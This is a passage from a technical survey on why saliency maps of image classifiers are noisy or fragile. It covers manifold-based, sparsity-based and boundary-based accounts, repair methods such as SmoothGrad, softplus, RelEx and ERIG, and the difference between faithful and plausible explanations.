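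Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that alignment has a weakness as a measure of clarity, because it depends on how the pixels are encoded. If we subtract 3 from the first input in the example and adjust the bias to compensate, the input becomes $(0, 4)$. The gradient is still $(1, 0)$ and the distance is still 3, but the alignment drops to zero. The same shift changed the maps from gradient times input.

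The account also does not establish what the more robust classifier does differently. Suppose every realistic input has the form $t(3, 4)$. Weights of $(1, 0)$ then give a score of $3t$, and weights of $(0.6, 0.8)$ give $5t$. These scores always have the same sign, so the two classifiers disagree only on inputs that never occur, even though one gradient highlights only the first coordinate and the other highlights both. If the coordinates can vary separately in realistic inputs, the first classifier ignores something that the second one uses.

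### Gradients along the data manifold

Realistic images fill only a small region of the space of possible pixel arrays. Researchers call this region the data manifold and often picture it as a smooth surface. A small step from a photograph can go along the surface, towards another plausible photograph, or off it, towards the same photograph with static added. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju argue that robust models' gradients make sense to people because those gradients point along the manifold.

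Their first theorem connects the direction of the gradient with the model's response to noise. Let $u$ be random noise of size $\sigma$, the same in every direction, let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of it that points off the manifold, and let $P$ project the gradient onto the directions along the manifold. Then

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P\,\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} = \lim_{\sigma \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]}$$

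The left-hand side is the share of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold. The right-hand side is the share of the model's response to noise that comes from off-manifold noise. Suppose a model has two inputs and a gradient of $(1, 3)$, and realistic inputs lie along a horizontal line, so that changing the second input moves off the manifold. Noise in the first input causes a mean squared change in the output of $\sigma^2$, and noise in the second causes one of $9\sigma^2$. Both shares are therefore 90 per cent.

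The theorem is close to an identity, because both sides measure how steep the function is in the same directions. It is harder to explain why robust training should flatten the function off the manifold in particular, since neither adversarial training nor a gradient penalty distinguishes between directions on and off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the rest of the training objective makes this distinction. In a linear model with weights of $(1, 3)$ whose realistic inputs all lie on the horizontal axis, the second weight is multiplied by zero for every realistic input. A penalty can reduce it from 3 to 0 without reducing accuracy, while reducing the first weight would weaken every prediction.

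The ripple function, $x_1 + a\sin(x_2/a)$, shows how this could affect fragility. If realistic inputs always have $x_2 = 0$, half of the gradient's squared length at the point $(1, 0)$ comes from the $x_2$ direction, which is off the manifold. Training that flattened the ripple would leave a gradient of $(1, 0)$ everywhere, making the map clearer and constant without changing the output on realistic inputs. The original map was correct about the function, but half of it reflected a slope that doesn't affect the output on those inputs.

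### Weights that training never reaches

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that ordinary training can leave slopes in directions perpendicular to the data. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, where only that layer's weights are trained and the data lie exactly in a linear subspace. Each step of gradient descent changes a neuron's weights by a weighted sum of training inputs, so any part of the weights perpendicular to all the data keeps its random initial value.

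They show that, with high probability, the part of the gradient outside the subspace has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{\ell}{d}}$$

where $k/m$ is the share of neurons that are active for the input and $\ell/d$ is the share of dimensions outside the subspace. For comparison, Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions capture 95 per cent of the variation in CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs. If the images lay exactly in those directions and half the neurons were active, the length would be at least 0.48, whatever the network had learned.

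Setting the leftover weights to zero would remove this part of the gradient without changing the output for any realistic input. A saliency map of the unmodified network therefore partly shows random numbers, but it is still accurate because the function does have these slopes. Melamed and colleagues prove that if enough dimensions lie outside the subspace, a small step into them can change the label. The noisy part of this network's map thus reflects a sensitivity that makes the model vulnerable, even though the prediction for the original image does not depend on it.

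Such a map could also be fragile. Only active neurons contribute to the gradient, so a perturbation that switches some neurons on and others off replaces one random pattern with another.

Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, and the 5 per cent of CIFAR-10's variation outside such a subspace may contain patterns that help predict the label. Melamed and colleagues found that starting with smaller weights, or penalising large weights strongly enough, shrank the part left over from the starting weights.

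### Signal and distractor

A gradient can lie along the manifold and still highlight irrelevant pixels, since changing the background of a photograph also produces a realistic photograph. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor consists of pixels that are statistically independent of the label, such as the background when cats and dogs appear in the same range of places. The signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves only pixels independent of the label.

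They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible for someone who knows exactly how likely each image is within each class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

The first term shows how to make the image more typical of class $i$, and the sum averages the same thing over all the classes. For example, suppose two classes are equally probable for an image, and their gradients are $(2, 5)$ and $(-2, 5)$, where the first number is for a pixel on the animal and the second is for a pixel in the background. The average is $(0, 5)$, so the classifier's gradient for the first class is $(2, 5) - (0, 5) = (2, 0)$. The background pixel strongly affects how typical the image looks, but its effect is the same for both classes, so it cancels. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the best possible classifier's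 gradient highlights only the signal, and they conjecture that people find gradients meaningful when they do this.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that in adversarially trained models that identify faces, the gradients trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, a classifier's behaviour away from the manifold is undefined if images there never occur, so Srinivas and colleagues define it using slightly noisy images. Part of the ideal classifier's good behaviour off the manifold therefore comes from that choice. Second, the background must be independent of the label. If most boats in a dataset are on water, the water is part of the signal. Srinivas and colleagues add that a dataset with many varied classes may have no distractor at all, in which case even an ideal gradient would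 not single out the object.

In a direct test, the letter A was placed above or below each MNIST digit, and noise was added to either the digit or the letter. A standard model was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust model.

### Weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness

Srinivas and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with added noise, and with adversarial training, each at a range of strengths. To estimate the manifold, they used an autoencoder, which compresses each image to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. They counted a direction as on the manifold if changing those numbers moves the reconstruction in that direction.

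They could not compute the ideal classifier's gradient, so they compared the networks' gradients with a substitute from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the cleaned-up version of an image with noise of size $\sigma$, then

$$\nabla \log p(x) = \frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

This quantity, the score, points in the direction that makes the image more typical. Srinivas and colleagues measured its similarity to each gradient with LPIPS, which compares an older classifier's internal responses to two pictures. As the training became stronger, all three training methods went through the same stages.

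| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Stronger than to on-manifold noise | As in a standard model | High | Looks like noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weaker than to on-manifold noise | Roughly unchanged | High | Most similar to the score |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Also weak | Falls steeply | Less similar again |

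This explains why gradients resemble the object most closely at an intermediate level of robustness. Very strong training makes the model insensitive even to changes that turn one realistic image into another, and a classifier needs to respond to some of those changes.

Some of the gradient's resemblance to the score may lie in a part of the gradient that plays no role in classification. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten logits. A term shared by all the logits has no effect on any prediction, yet it counts ten times in this sum. They found no qualitative difference when they used only the predicted class's logit, but that logit also contains the shared term.

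In the middle regime, the model's response to on-manifold noise hardly changes. This suggests that robust training removes only sensitivity that never affected realistic inputs, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because anything the autoencoder cannot rebuild from 128 numbers counts as off the manifold. That would include the faint but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, so the result would look much the same if the model had instead stopped relying on those patterns.

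Accuracy on ordinary images is a useful check because removing a truly irrelevant sensitivity should not reduce it. Aggarwal and colleagues found that training with small perturbation budgets can reduce accuracy very little, but stronger training lowers it more. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet with a penalty on the sum of absolute loss gradients, without showing it any perturbed images.

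| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% |

The gradients of the penalised and adversarially trained networks looked alike and followed the edges in the images. Both networks were also more than 6 percentage points less accurate than the standard one on ordinary images, so retraining at this strength changed how the model treats realistic inputs. Even equal accuracy would not rule out such a change, because two models can be right equally often on different images or for different reasons.

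### Far from any photograph

The manifold account concerns small steps from realistic images, and a model that behaves well there can still behave strangely elsewhere. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the full set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent probability. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the probability passed that threshold, and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in.

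In CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional space, ordinary photographs of one class vary substantially in about 10 directions, but the pictures that a standard network accepted as members of a class varied in about 3,060. Across 18 networks, the number of directions fell as robustness rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust. Most of the accepted pictures looked like noise to a person, including those accepted by a network with 43 per cent accuracy under attack. The pictures accepted by a network with 71 per cent accuracy under attack included recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

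The fixed threshold makes the networks somewhat hard to compare. Robust networks typically assign only 60 to 70 per cent confidence to a photograph they classify correctly, so a 90 per cent threshold is more extreme for them than for a standard network. This could account for part of the difference, but it does not explain why robust networks still accept so much noise. A clear gradient on a photograph shows that the model is sensitive to recognisable features in that photograph, but the same model may be confident about pictures that contain no such features.

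### Why attacks on single pixels favour sparse maps

The third account starts from the kind of perturbation that adversarial training uses. Most of the work on images lets every pixel value change by up to $\epsilon$. Gong, Dou and Farnia set out the consequence for small $\epsilon$ in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*. The worst perturbation moves each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, so

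$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the gradients' absolute values. Statisticians have long used penalties of this form to push unimportant coefficients to zero.

The table shows the effect by comparing two linear classifiers on the input $(1, 0.9)$, where the second feature carries almost as much evidence as the first. Their weight vectors have nearly the same Euclidean length, but one classifier uses a single feature and the other uses both.

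| | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 1 | 0.99 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1.4 |
| Score for (1, 0.9) | 1 | 1.33 |
| Change per input needed to reach the boundary | 1 | 0.95 |
| Euclidean distance to the boundary | 1 | 1.34 |

If the attacker can change each input separately, the sparse classifier is slightly safer, because spreading the weight across both inputs lets the attacker shift the output more. The classifier that uses both inputs is clearly safer if the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length. The kind of attack used in training therefore affects what the saliency map looks like.

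Gong and colleagues make use of this by choosing other limits. One penalises the gradient patch by patch, to favour connected regions over scattered pixels. Another discourages gradients outside the areas marked on a reference map, such as a record of where experts looked. A model trained with the second limit could produce maps that match the experts' gaze because it was trained to, so the match alone would be poor evidence that the model had discovered the same features on its own.

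### The sparsity theorem and its limits

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (October 2026) turn the rough argument into a theorem about ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow without limit, while the budget $\epsilon$ and a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, shrink to zero together. The best networks then approach a classifier that has the lowest possible loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

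$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

The first term is the sum of the absolute gradients, averaged over the data. The second measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$, which favours $(1, 0)$ over $(0.7, 0.7)$.

The theorem describes the networks that minimize the training objective, but gradient descent may not find them. Lunk and colleagues also note that their objective is a variant of adversarial training and that they have not extended the proof to deep networks or more than two classes. A small sum of absolute gradients makes sparse maps more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

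The theorem also assumes that realistic inputs occur everywhere in the region under study, which limits how much it can explain. With no off-manifold directions, equally good classifiers can differ only where the loss allows a tie. Absolute error allows one where both labels are equally likely, but with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, at most one function achieves the minimum, so the budget cannot affect which one is chosen. The sparsity of real networks trained with cross-entropy must therefore depend partly on conditions that disappear in the limit, such as a finite budget.

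An experiment with points in a square fits the theorem well. In the middle of the square, Lunk and colleagues assigned one of two labels at random with equal probability, so every boundary there is equally accurate in the long run. A standard network drew a very irregular boundary around its training points. An adversarially trained network drew a short boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient depends on a single input. When the researchers limited the Euclidean length of the perturbations instead, the boundary ran diagonally. The training method changed how the network classified realistic points in the middle of the square, even though no method could classify them more accurately in the long run.

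They also checked the result on images, using a measure of sparsity that runs from 0 to 1, like the Gini index. In networks with one hidden layer that classified CIFAR-10 images as frogs or ships, sparsity was 0.12 after standard training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. In ResNet-18 networks trained on all ten classes, sparsity rose with the size of the perturbations allowed in training, and even small perturbations made the maps sparser with almost no loss of accuracy.

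The most informative check used a different type of attack. Training a ResNet-18 against perturbations of limited Euclidean length made its gradients smaller but not sparser, as the theory predicts. Yet Srinivas and colleagues used the same type of training for their CIFAR-10 networks, whose gradients came to resemble the diffusion model's score. Sparsity is therefore not what makes a gradient look like the object, and the two properties need separate explanations.

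Weight decay alone made the ResNet-18 no more robust and hardly changed the sparsity. A strong enough penalty should shrink leftover random weights, so this is some evidence that they are not the main source of noisy maps in deep networks, although the penalty may have been too weak. In an ImageNet network trained with a budget of 1/255, very few gradients were exactly zero, but most were extremely close. The dark areas of such a map therefore show pixels to which the model is almost, but not completely, insensitive.

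This account gives the clearest reason of the three to think that retraining can change which features a model relies on. In the two-input example, the retrained classifier, with weights of $(1, 0)$, no longer uses a feature that was nearly as informative as the one it kept. Its sparser map is accurate, but the same map would be wrong for the old classifier, which used both features.

None of these explanations implies a limit on how quickly the gradient changes from one image to the next. For example, the gradients $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$ are equally sparse and have the same sum, but a saliency map that changes from one to the other moves all the importance to a different pixel.

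## Changing the attribution method and leaving the model alone

Adversarial training can improve a saliency map only by changing the model. The opposite experiment keeps a standard model fixed and changes the attribution method. If the new map is good, the model can't be the only cause of the old map's flaws.

### Boundaries that are not there

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, begin with the idea that explaining a label means explaining which side of a decision boundary the input is on. A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary, and its gradient is perpendicular to that boundary everywhere. ("Normal" in the title is the mathematical term for perpendicular.)

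The logits of a ReLU network are linear functions of the pixels only within small regions, where no unit switches on or off. The gradient at an image describes the linear function in that image's region. If the nearest decision boundary lies in another region, the gradient may be perpendicular to a boundary that would exist only if that linear function continued beyond its region.

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show this:

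$$S(x_1, x_2) = 1 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

Suppose the label is "yes" when $S$ is positive. At $(2, 0.75)$ the score is 2 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so all the importance goes to $x_1$. But the score stops falling once $x_1$ drops to 1, and no change to $x_1$ alone can alter the label, even though extending the linear function would put a boundary at $x_1 = 0$. The nearest point on the actual boundary is $(1.5, 1.75)$, where the gradient is $(1, -2)$. The shortest path to a different label is mostly an increase in $x_2$, which has zero importance in the original map.

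Wang and colleagues' first proposition limits the gap between the two gradients. Let $x'$ be the nearest boundary point and $n$ the gradient there, and suppose that, out to that distance, the gradient differs from its value at $x$ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance from $x$. Then

$$\|n - \nabla S(x)\| \le \lambda\, \|x - x'\|$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the boundary is 0.2 away, the gap is at most 0.1. The proposition follows directly from applying the assumption to $x$ and $x'$. It shows why a stable gradient is a good guide to the nearby boundary, but standard models lack the stability it assumes. Label robustness alone isn't enough, because moving the boundary further away loosens the bound. On ImageNet, the search for boundary points ended at an average distance of 0.55 for a standard ResNet-50 and 2.62 for a robust one, so $\lambda$ would have to be nearly five times smaller to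 keep the bound the same.

The gap did shrink in practice. The average distance between an image's gradient and the gradient at the boundary point was 8.48 for the standard network and 0.41 for the robust one. Some of this difference may be due to scale, because robust models tend to have smaller gradients and Wang and colleagues evidently didn't rescale the gradients before comparing them. If they had rescaled each gradient to length 1, no distance could have exceeded 2.

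The definition of $n$ also has a flaw. Two classes meet where their logits are equal, so the boundary's normal vector is the gradient of the difference between the logits. Wang and colleagues instead use the gradient of the predicted class's logit alone. That gradient can include a term shared by all the logits, which does not affect where the boundary lies. Using the difference would fix this.

### Maps computed from the boundary

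Wang and colleagues turn the idea into two attribution methods. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at $x'$ instead of at $x$. Boundary-based integrated gradients uses $x'$ as the baseline, so it averages gradients along the line from the boundary to the input. In the two-unit example it gives $(0.5, 1.5)$, which sums to the whole score of 2. Ordinary integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives $(1, 0)$. Both are correct, but the first compares this input with the nearest one that has another label, while the second compares it with a blank one. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) also favours adversarial examples as baselines, on the grounds that attribution then becomes a search for the features that change the model's decision.

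Finding the exact nearest boundary is computationally intractable for large networks, so Wang and colleagues ran three adversarial attacks and kept the closest result. For the standard ImageNet network, the attacks changed the label of only 72.1 per cent of the images. For the rest, the method used the last point the first attack reached, which was not across any boundary. Even a successful attack may end far from the nearest boundary. On CIFAR-10, for example, adding a second attack cut the average distance from 0.412 to 0.120.

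They tested the maps on 1,500 ImageNet pictures in which a person had drawn a box around the object. The table gives two of their four measures.

| Attribution method | Positive importance that falls inside the box: standard | Robust | Importance inside the box that is positive: standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 47% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 47% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
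| SmoothGrad | 55% | 62% | 50% | 51% |
| Integrated gradients | 50% | 65% | 51% | 65% |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 54% | 74% | 87% | 92% |

The boundary-based saliency map is the most direct test of the theory, and it did no better than the plain gradient. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of boundary carries too little information. Boundary-based integrated gradients did much better, though on the standard network it only matched SmoothGrad on the first measure. On that measure, replacing the input gradient with boundary-based integrated gradients gained 7 points, retraining the network gained 13, and doing both gained 27. The gain from retraining suggests that the method alone was not at fault.

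Part of the gain from the boundary-based method may come from how it calculates scores. To lower a logit, an attack mostly moves each pixel against its gradient, so the difference $x_i - x'_i$ tends to have the same sign as the gradient. Multiplying the two makes most scores positive and roughly squares the gradient. Squaring gradients of 3 and 1 changes their shares of the total importance from 75 and 25 per cent to 90 and 10. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the choice of reference point explains some of the high positive percentages.

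A map that agrees with the boxes isn't necessarily faithful, because the network may rely on something outside them. Wang and colleagues also found that many boxes missed relevant objects or were too large. They provide better evidence with a picture of a black dog and a white dog, which the network labelled "Labrador retriever". Integrated gradients could highlight either dog, depending on whether the baseline was black or white. The boundary-based method highlighted the black dog, and a test with altered pictures supported that result.

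Boundary-based maps may still be fragile. If an image is almost equally far from two pieces of boundary, a tiny change to the image can change which piece is nearer, and the map may change completely.

### SmoothGrad explains a smoothed model

Smoothing deals with fragility more directly. SmoothGrad averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of an input. Wang and colleagues prove in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that, with unlimited copies, this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, of the kind that Kaur and colleagues tested. The smoothed model's output is the original model's output averaged over the same noise. The steadier map therefore correctly describes the smoothed model, but the original model still makes the predictions.

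The substitution sometimes helps. Averaging the ripple function $x_1 + 0.01\sin(100x_2)$ over noise of 0.03 shrinks the ripple to about 1 per cent of its height. The gradient is then almost exactly $(1, 0)$ everywhere, which better shows what the score depends on over the whole range of inputs.

But smoothing can also hide a pattern that the model relies on. Suppose a faint pattern has a strength of $+0.01$ in pictures of cats and $-0.01$ in pictures of dogs, and the network's score rises linearly from $-1$ to $+1$ between those two values and is flat beyond them. The slope at zero is 100. If the noise in the pattern's strength is 0.1, the slope of the averaged function is only about 8, and its score for a cat is about 0.08 instead of 1. The SmoothGrad map would correctly describe this averaged model, which barely uses the pattern, but the real model relies on it completely. If the network's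 score were linear in the pattern's strength everywhere, averaging would not change the slope.

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast the smoothed gradient can change:

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(x')\| \le \frac{2F}{\sigma^2}\,\|x - x'\|$$

where $F$ is the largest absolute value of the output. Doubling the noise cuts the limit to a quarter. Since the limit depends only on the noise and the size of the output, it is the same for a trained network and a random one. Steadiness guaranteed in this way is therefore no evidence about what the network has learned.

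### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network's units instead of averaging over noisy images. To compute the map, they replace each ReLU with

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input $z$ passes zero, but a softplus unit's slope rises gradually, at a rate set by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, a value reported to work well, the slope is 0.27 at $z = -1$ and 0.73 at $z = 1$. The bound on how much a perturbation can change the rescaled gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a stronger guarantee that the map will stay steady.

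"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" proves that, for a single ReLU unit, replacing ReLU with softplus gives the same gradient as SmoothGrad with nearly normal noise. The theorem doesn't extend to deeper networks, where the paper reports only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps. Both methods largely restored the original maps of manipulated images. When the attacker targeted the smoothed maps directly, they were still much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed ones. Softplus needs one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

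The ReLU network still makes the predictions, so here too the map describes a different function. The difference isn't always small. With $\beta = 1$, a unit whose input is zero outputs 0.69 instead of 0, and such changes can build up over many layers. Anyone using these maps should at least check that the softplus network predicts the same label.

### What smoothing costs

*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proves that smoothing a non-robust model makes its explanations strictly more robust, but that SmoothGrad's maps can become less faithful as they become more robust. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) shows that the expected distance between a SmoothGrad map and the plain gradient is at most a constant times $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the added noise.

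Ye and Farnia tested another kind of stability by training networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and comparing their maps for the same test image. The SmoothGrad maps were much more alike than the plain gradient maps. Like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, they conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose. Smoothing is better suited to studying the subject of the pictures than to debugging one network.

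A departure from the plain gradient is a loss of faithfulness only if the plain gradient is the right answer. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) instead measures faithfulness by how well a map predicts the change in the output when the input is perturbed. On MNIST, more smoothing always made the maps steadier, while the prediction error first fell and then rose, so moderate smoothing improved both steadiness and faithfulness.

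*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) defines the explanation gap as the difference between the gradients of the real function and the smoothed one. It estimates this gap from how much a method changes the average fineness of the map's detail. In a small network for ImageNette, SmoothGrad lowered the fineness from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. The plain gradient of a network trained with softplus units from the start had a fineness of 0.202 and, by definition, no gap. SmoothGrad's gap was much smaller in two networks trained on ImageNet, at 0.017 for a ResNet-50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer. But two very different maps can have equally fine detail, so a small estimated gap doesn't prove that the gradients agree.

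### A mask that survives perturbation

Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, propose a method called RelEx that doesn't display a gradient at all. It searches for a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that lets the network recognise the class in noisy copies $x_i$ of the image:

$$\min_m\; -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log f(m \odot x_i) + \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 + \lambda_2 B(m)$$

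Here $f$ is the probability of the class, $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, and $B$ penalises evidence for the class left outside the mask. Lim and colleagues prove that the perturbation needed to make the masked picture lose its class has a length of at least

$$\frac{2c}{M\,(D + 2G)}$$

where $M$ is the mask's total, $\|m\|_1$, and $c$ is how far the loss can rise before the class is lost. $G$ is the length of the gradient of $\log f$ at the original image, and $D$ is the size of the change in that gradient when the image is perturbed. Halving the mask's total doubles this length if nothing else changes. But a smaller mask may leave out pixels that the classifier needs, which is the trade-off they describe between the robustness and the accuracy of an explanation. Only the robustness side follows from their theorem. For accuracy they cite an upper limit on the loss that rises with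 $\|m\|_1$, and a higher limit on the loss doesn't imply better accuracy.

The RelEx experiments perturbed ImageNet pictures until the label changed, computed a map for each perturbed picture and used it as a mask. They then scored each map from 0 to 1 by whether its pixels were enough to restore the original class and whether removing them destroyed it. At the smallest perturbation, RelEx scored 0.94 for a standard ResNet-50, and the next best method, SmoothGrad, scored 0.18. For a robust network, RelEx scored 0.78 and Grad-CAM scored 0.58.

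The comparison favours RelEx because RelEx chooses its mask to do nearly what the test measures. Its search may even create the evidence it finds, much as an adversarial attack does. When Lim and colleagues searched for masks for all ten classes in 400 CIFAR-10 pictures of a single class, the network's scores were close to 1 for every class. They interpret this as evidence that RelEx can extract whatever support a picture contains for any class, but each picture is unlikely to have contained strong support for all ten. RelEx also scored higher on the standard network than on the robust one, unlike every other method they tested on both. This would make sense if the search creates evidence, because standard networks are easier to fool.

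The rank correlation between RelEx's maps before and after a perturbation was also about the same as for other methods, so its maps were no steadier. Lim and colleagues themselves blame misleading maps mainly on the models.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies saliency maps pixel by pixel. The procedure reduces each map to its most important pixels, smooths the result over noisy copies of the image, and certifies which pixels stay important or unimportant under any perturbation up to a certain Euclidean length. The paper applies it to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. Because the procedure works with any attribution method, it could also certify the output of an edge detector that does not use the network.

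*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass as a game in which two players choose at each unit whether to stop or continue. Making their choices less abrupt reproduces the gradient of a softplus network. Other versions keep the real network's activations and change only the backward rules. On a vision transformer, one such version located objects better than all the methods compared with it. Changing only the backward rules avoids substituting another network, but the resulting map need not be the gradient of any function, which makes it harder to check.

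Entropy-regularised integrated gradients, or ERIG, uses exact gradients of the unmodified model. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, move from a baseline to the image in small steps and divide each change in the output among the pixels with the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$. A larger $\tau$ makes the weights more equal. They separate the effect of a perturbation on the map into a part due to the change in the model's output along the path and a part due to the change in the weights. Their limit on the second part is inversely proportional to $\tau$.

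In the reported tests on 11 networks, ERIG was about 47 times as stable as the next best method on average, but its fidelity scores were only 0.44 per cent better. Flatter maps may explain much of the gain in stability. Suppose a perturbation swaps two pixels' gradients from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$. With $\tau = 3$, the first pixel's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27. With $\tau = 30$, it falls only from 0.525 to 0.475, but the ranking still reverses. The fidelity scores depend only on rankings, which could be why they hardly changed. A very large $\tau$ gives every pixel almost the same importance.

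SmoothGrad scored lowest in every network shown on two of the three fidelity tests, both of which restore pixels in order of importance. This is further evidence that a steady map can be a poor guide to the model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because SmoothGrad estimates slopes, while the other methods divide up a change in the output.

### What a repair can show about the source

Enough smoothing can steady the map of any function, so a steadier map alone doesn't show that the old method was at fault. The evidence is much stronger if the new map also better predicts how the original model responds to changes in the highlighted features. The model must then have depended steadily on those features in a way the old map failed to show. Integrated gradients gives better predictions for the ripple function, but the localisation and stability scores for real networks don't test how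 well a map predicts the model's responses.

For smoothing, researchers could find the smallest amount of noise that makes the maps steady, then check whether $f_\sigma$ and $f$ give realistic images the same labels and similar scores. If so, the predictions did not depend on the slopes that smoothing removed, and the mistake was to read those slopes as reasons for the predictions. The model could still be vulnerable, because slopes that don't affect realistic images can help an attacker change a label. If the smoothed model made many more errors, the slopes may have helped the original model classify images correctly, like the slope for the faint pattern in cats and dogs. But some errors could also occur because noisy images differ from those a standard network was trained on.

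A failed repair is harder to interpret. The boundary-based saliency map may have failed because the nearest boundary is the wrong thing to examine, because the attacks didn't find it, or because the network relies on pixels outside the boxes. Failure counts against the model only when independent evidence shows that its reasoning changes between two similar inputs, as with the decision tree in *ExSum*.

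## What a stable or clear map justifies believing

Researchers can test a saliency map by planting patterns in the data or altering the network. A doctor or an auditor usually has only a prediction and a map, and must decide what the map justifies believing. If a map stays the same under small changes to the image, it does not depend on the exact pixel values. If it clearly outlines an object, the method gave that object high scores. Neither property shows that the prediction depended on the highlighted pixels.

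### Faithful maps and convincing maps

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction (faithfulness) and how convincing it looks to people (plausibility). They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would rely on reasoning that played no part in the prediction.

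People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, although the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model works.

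They also expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because every simplification loses information. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task, model or group of inputs. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray can use a coarse map, but someone looking for a hairline fracture needs a much more precise one.

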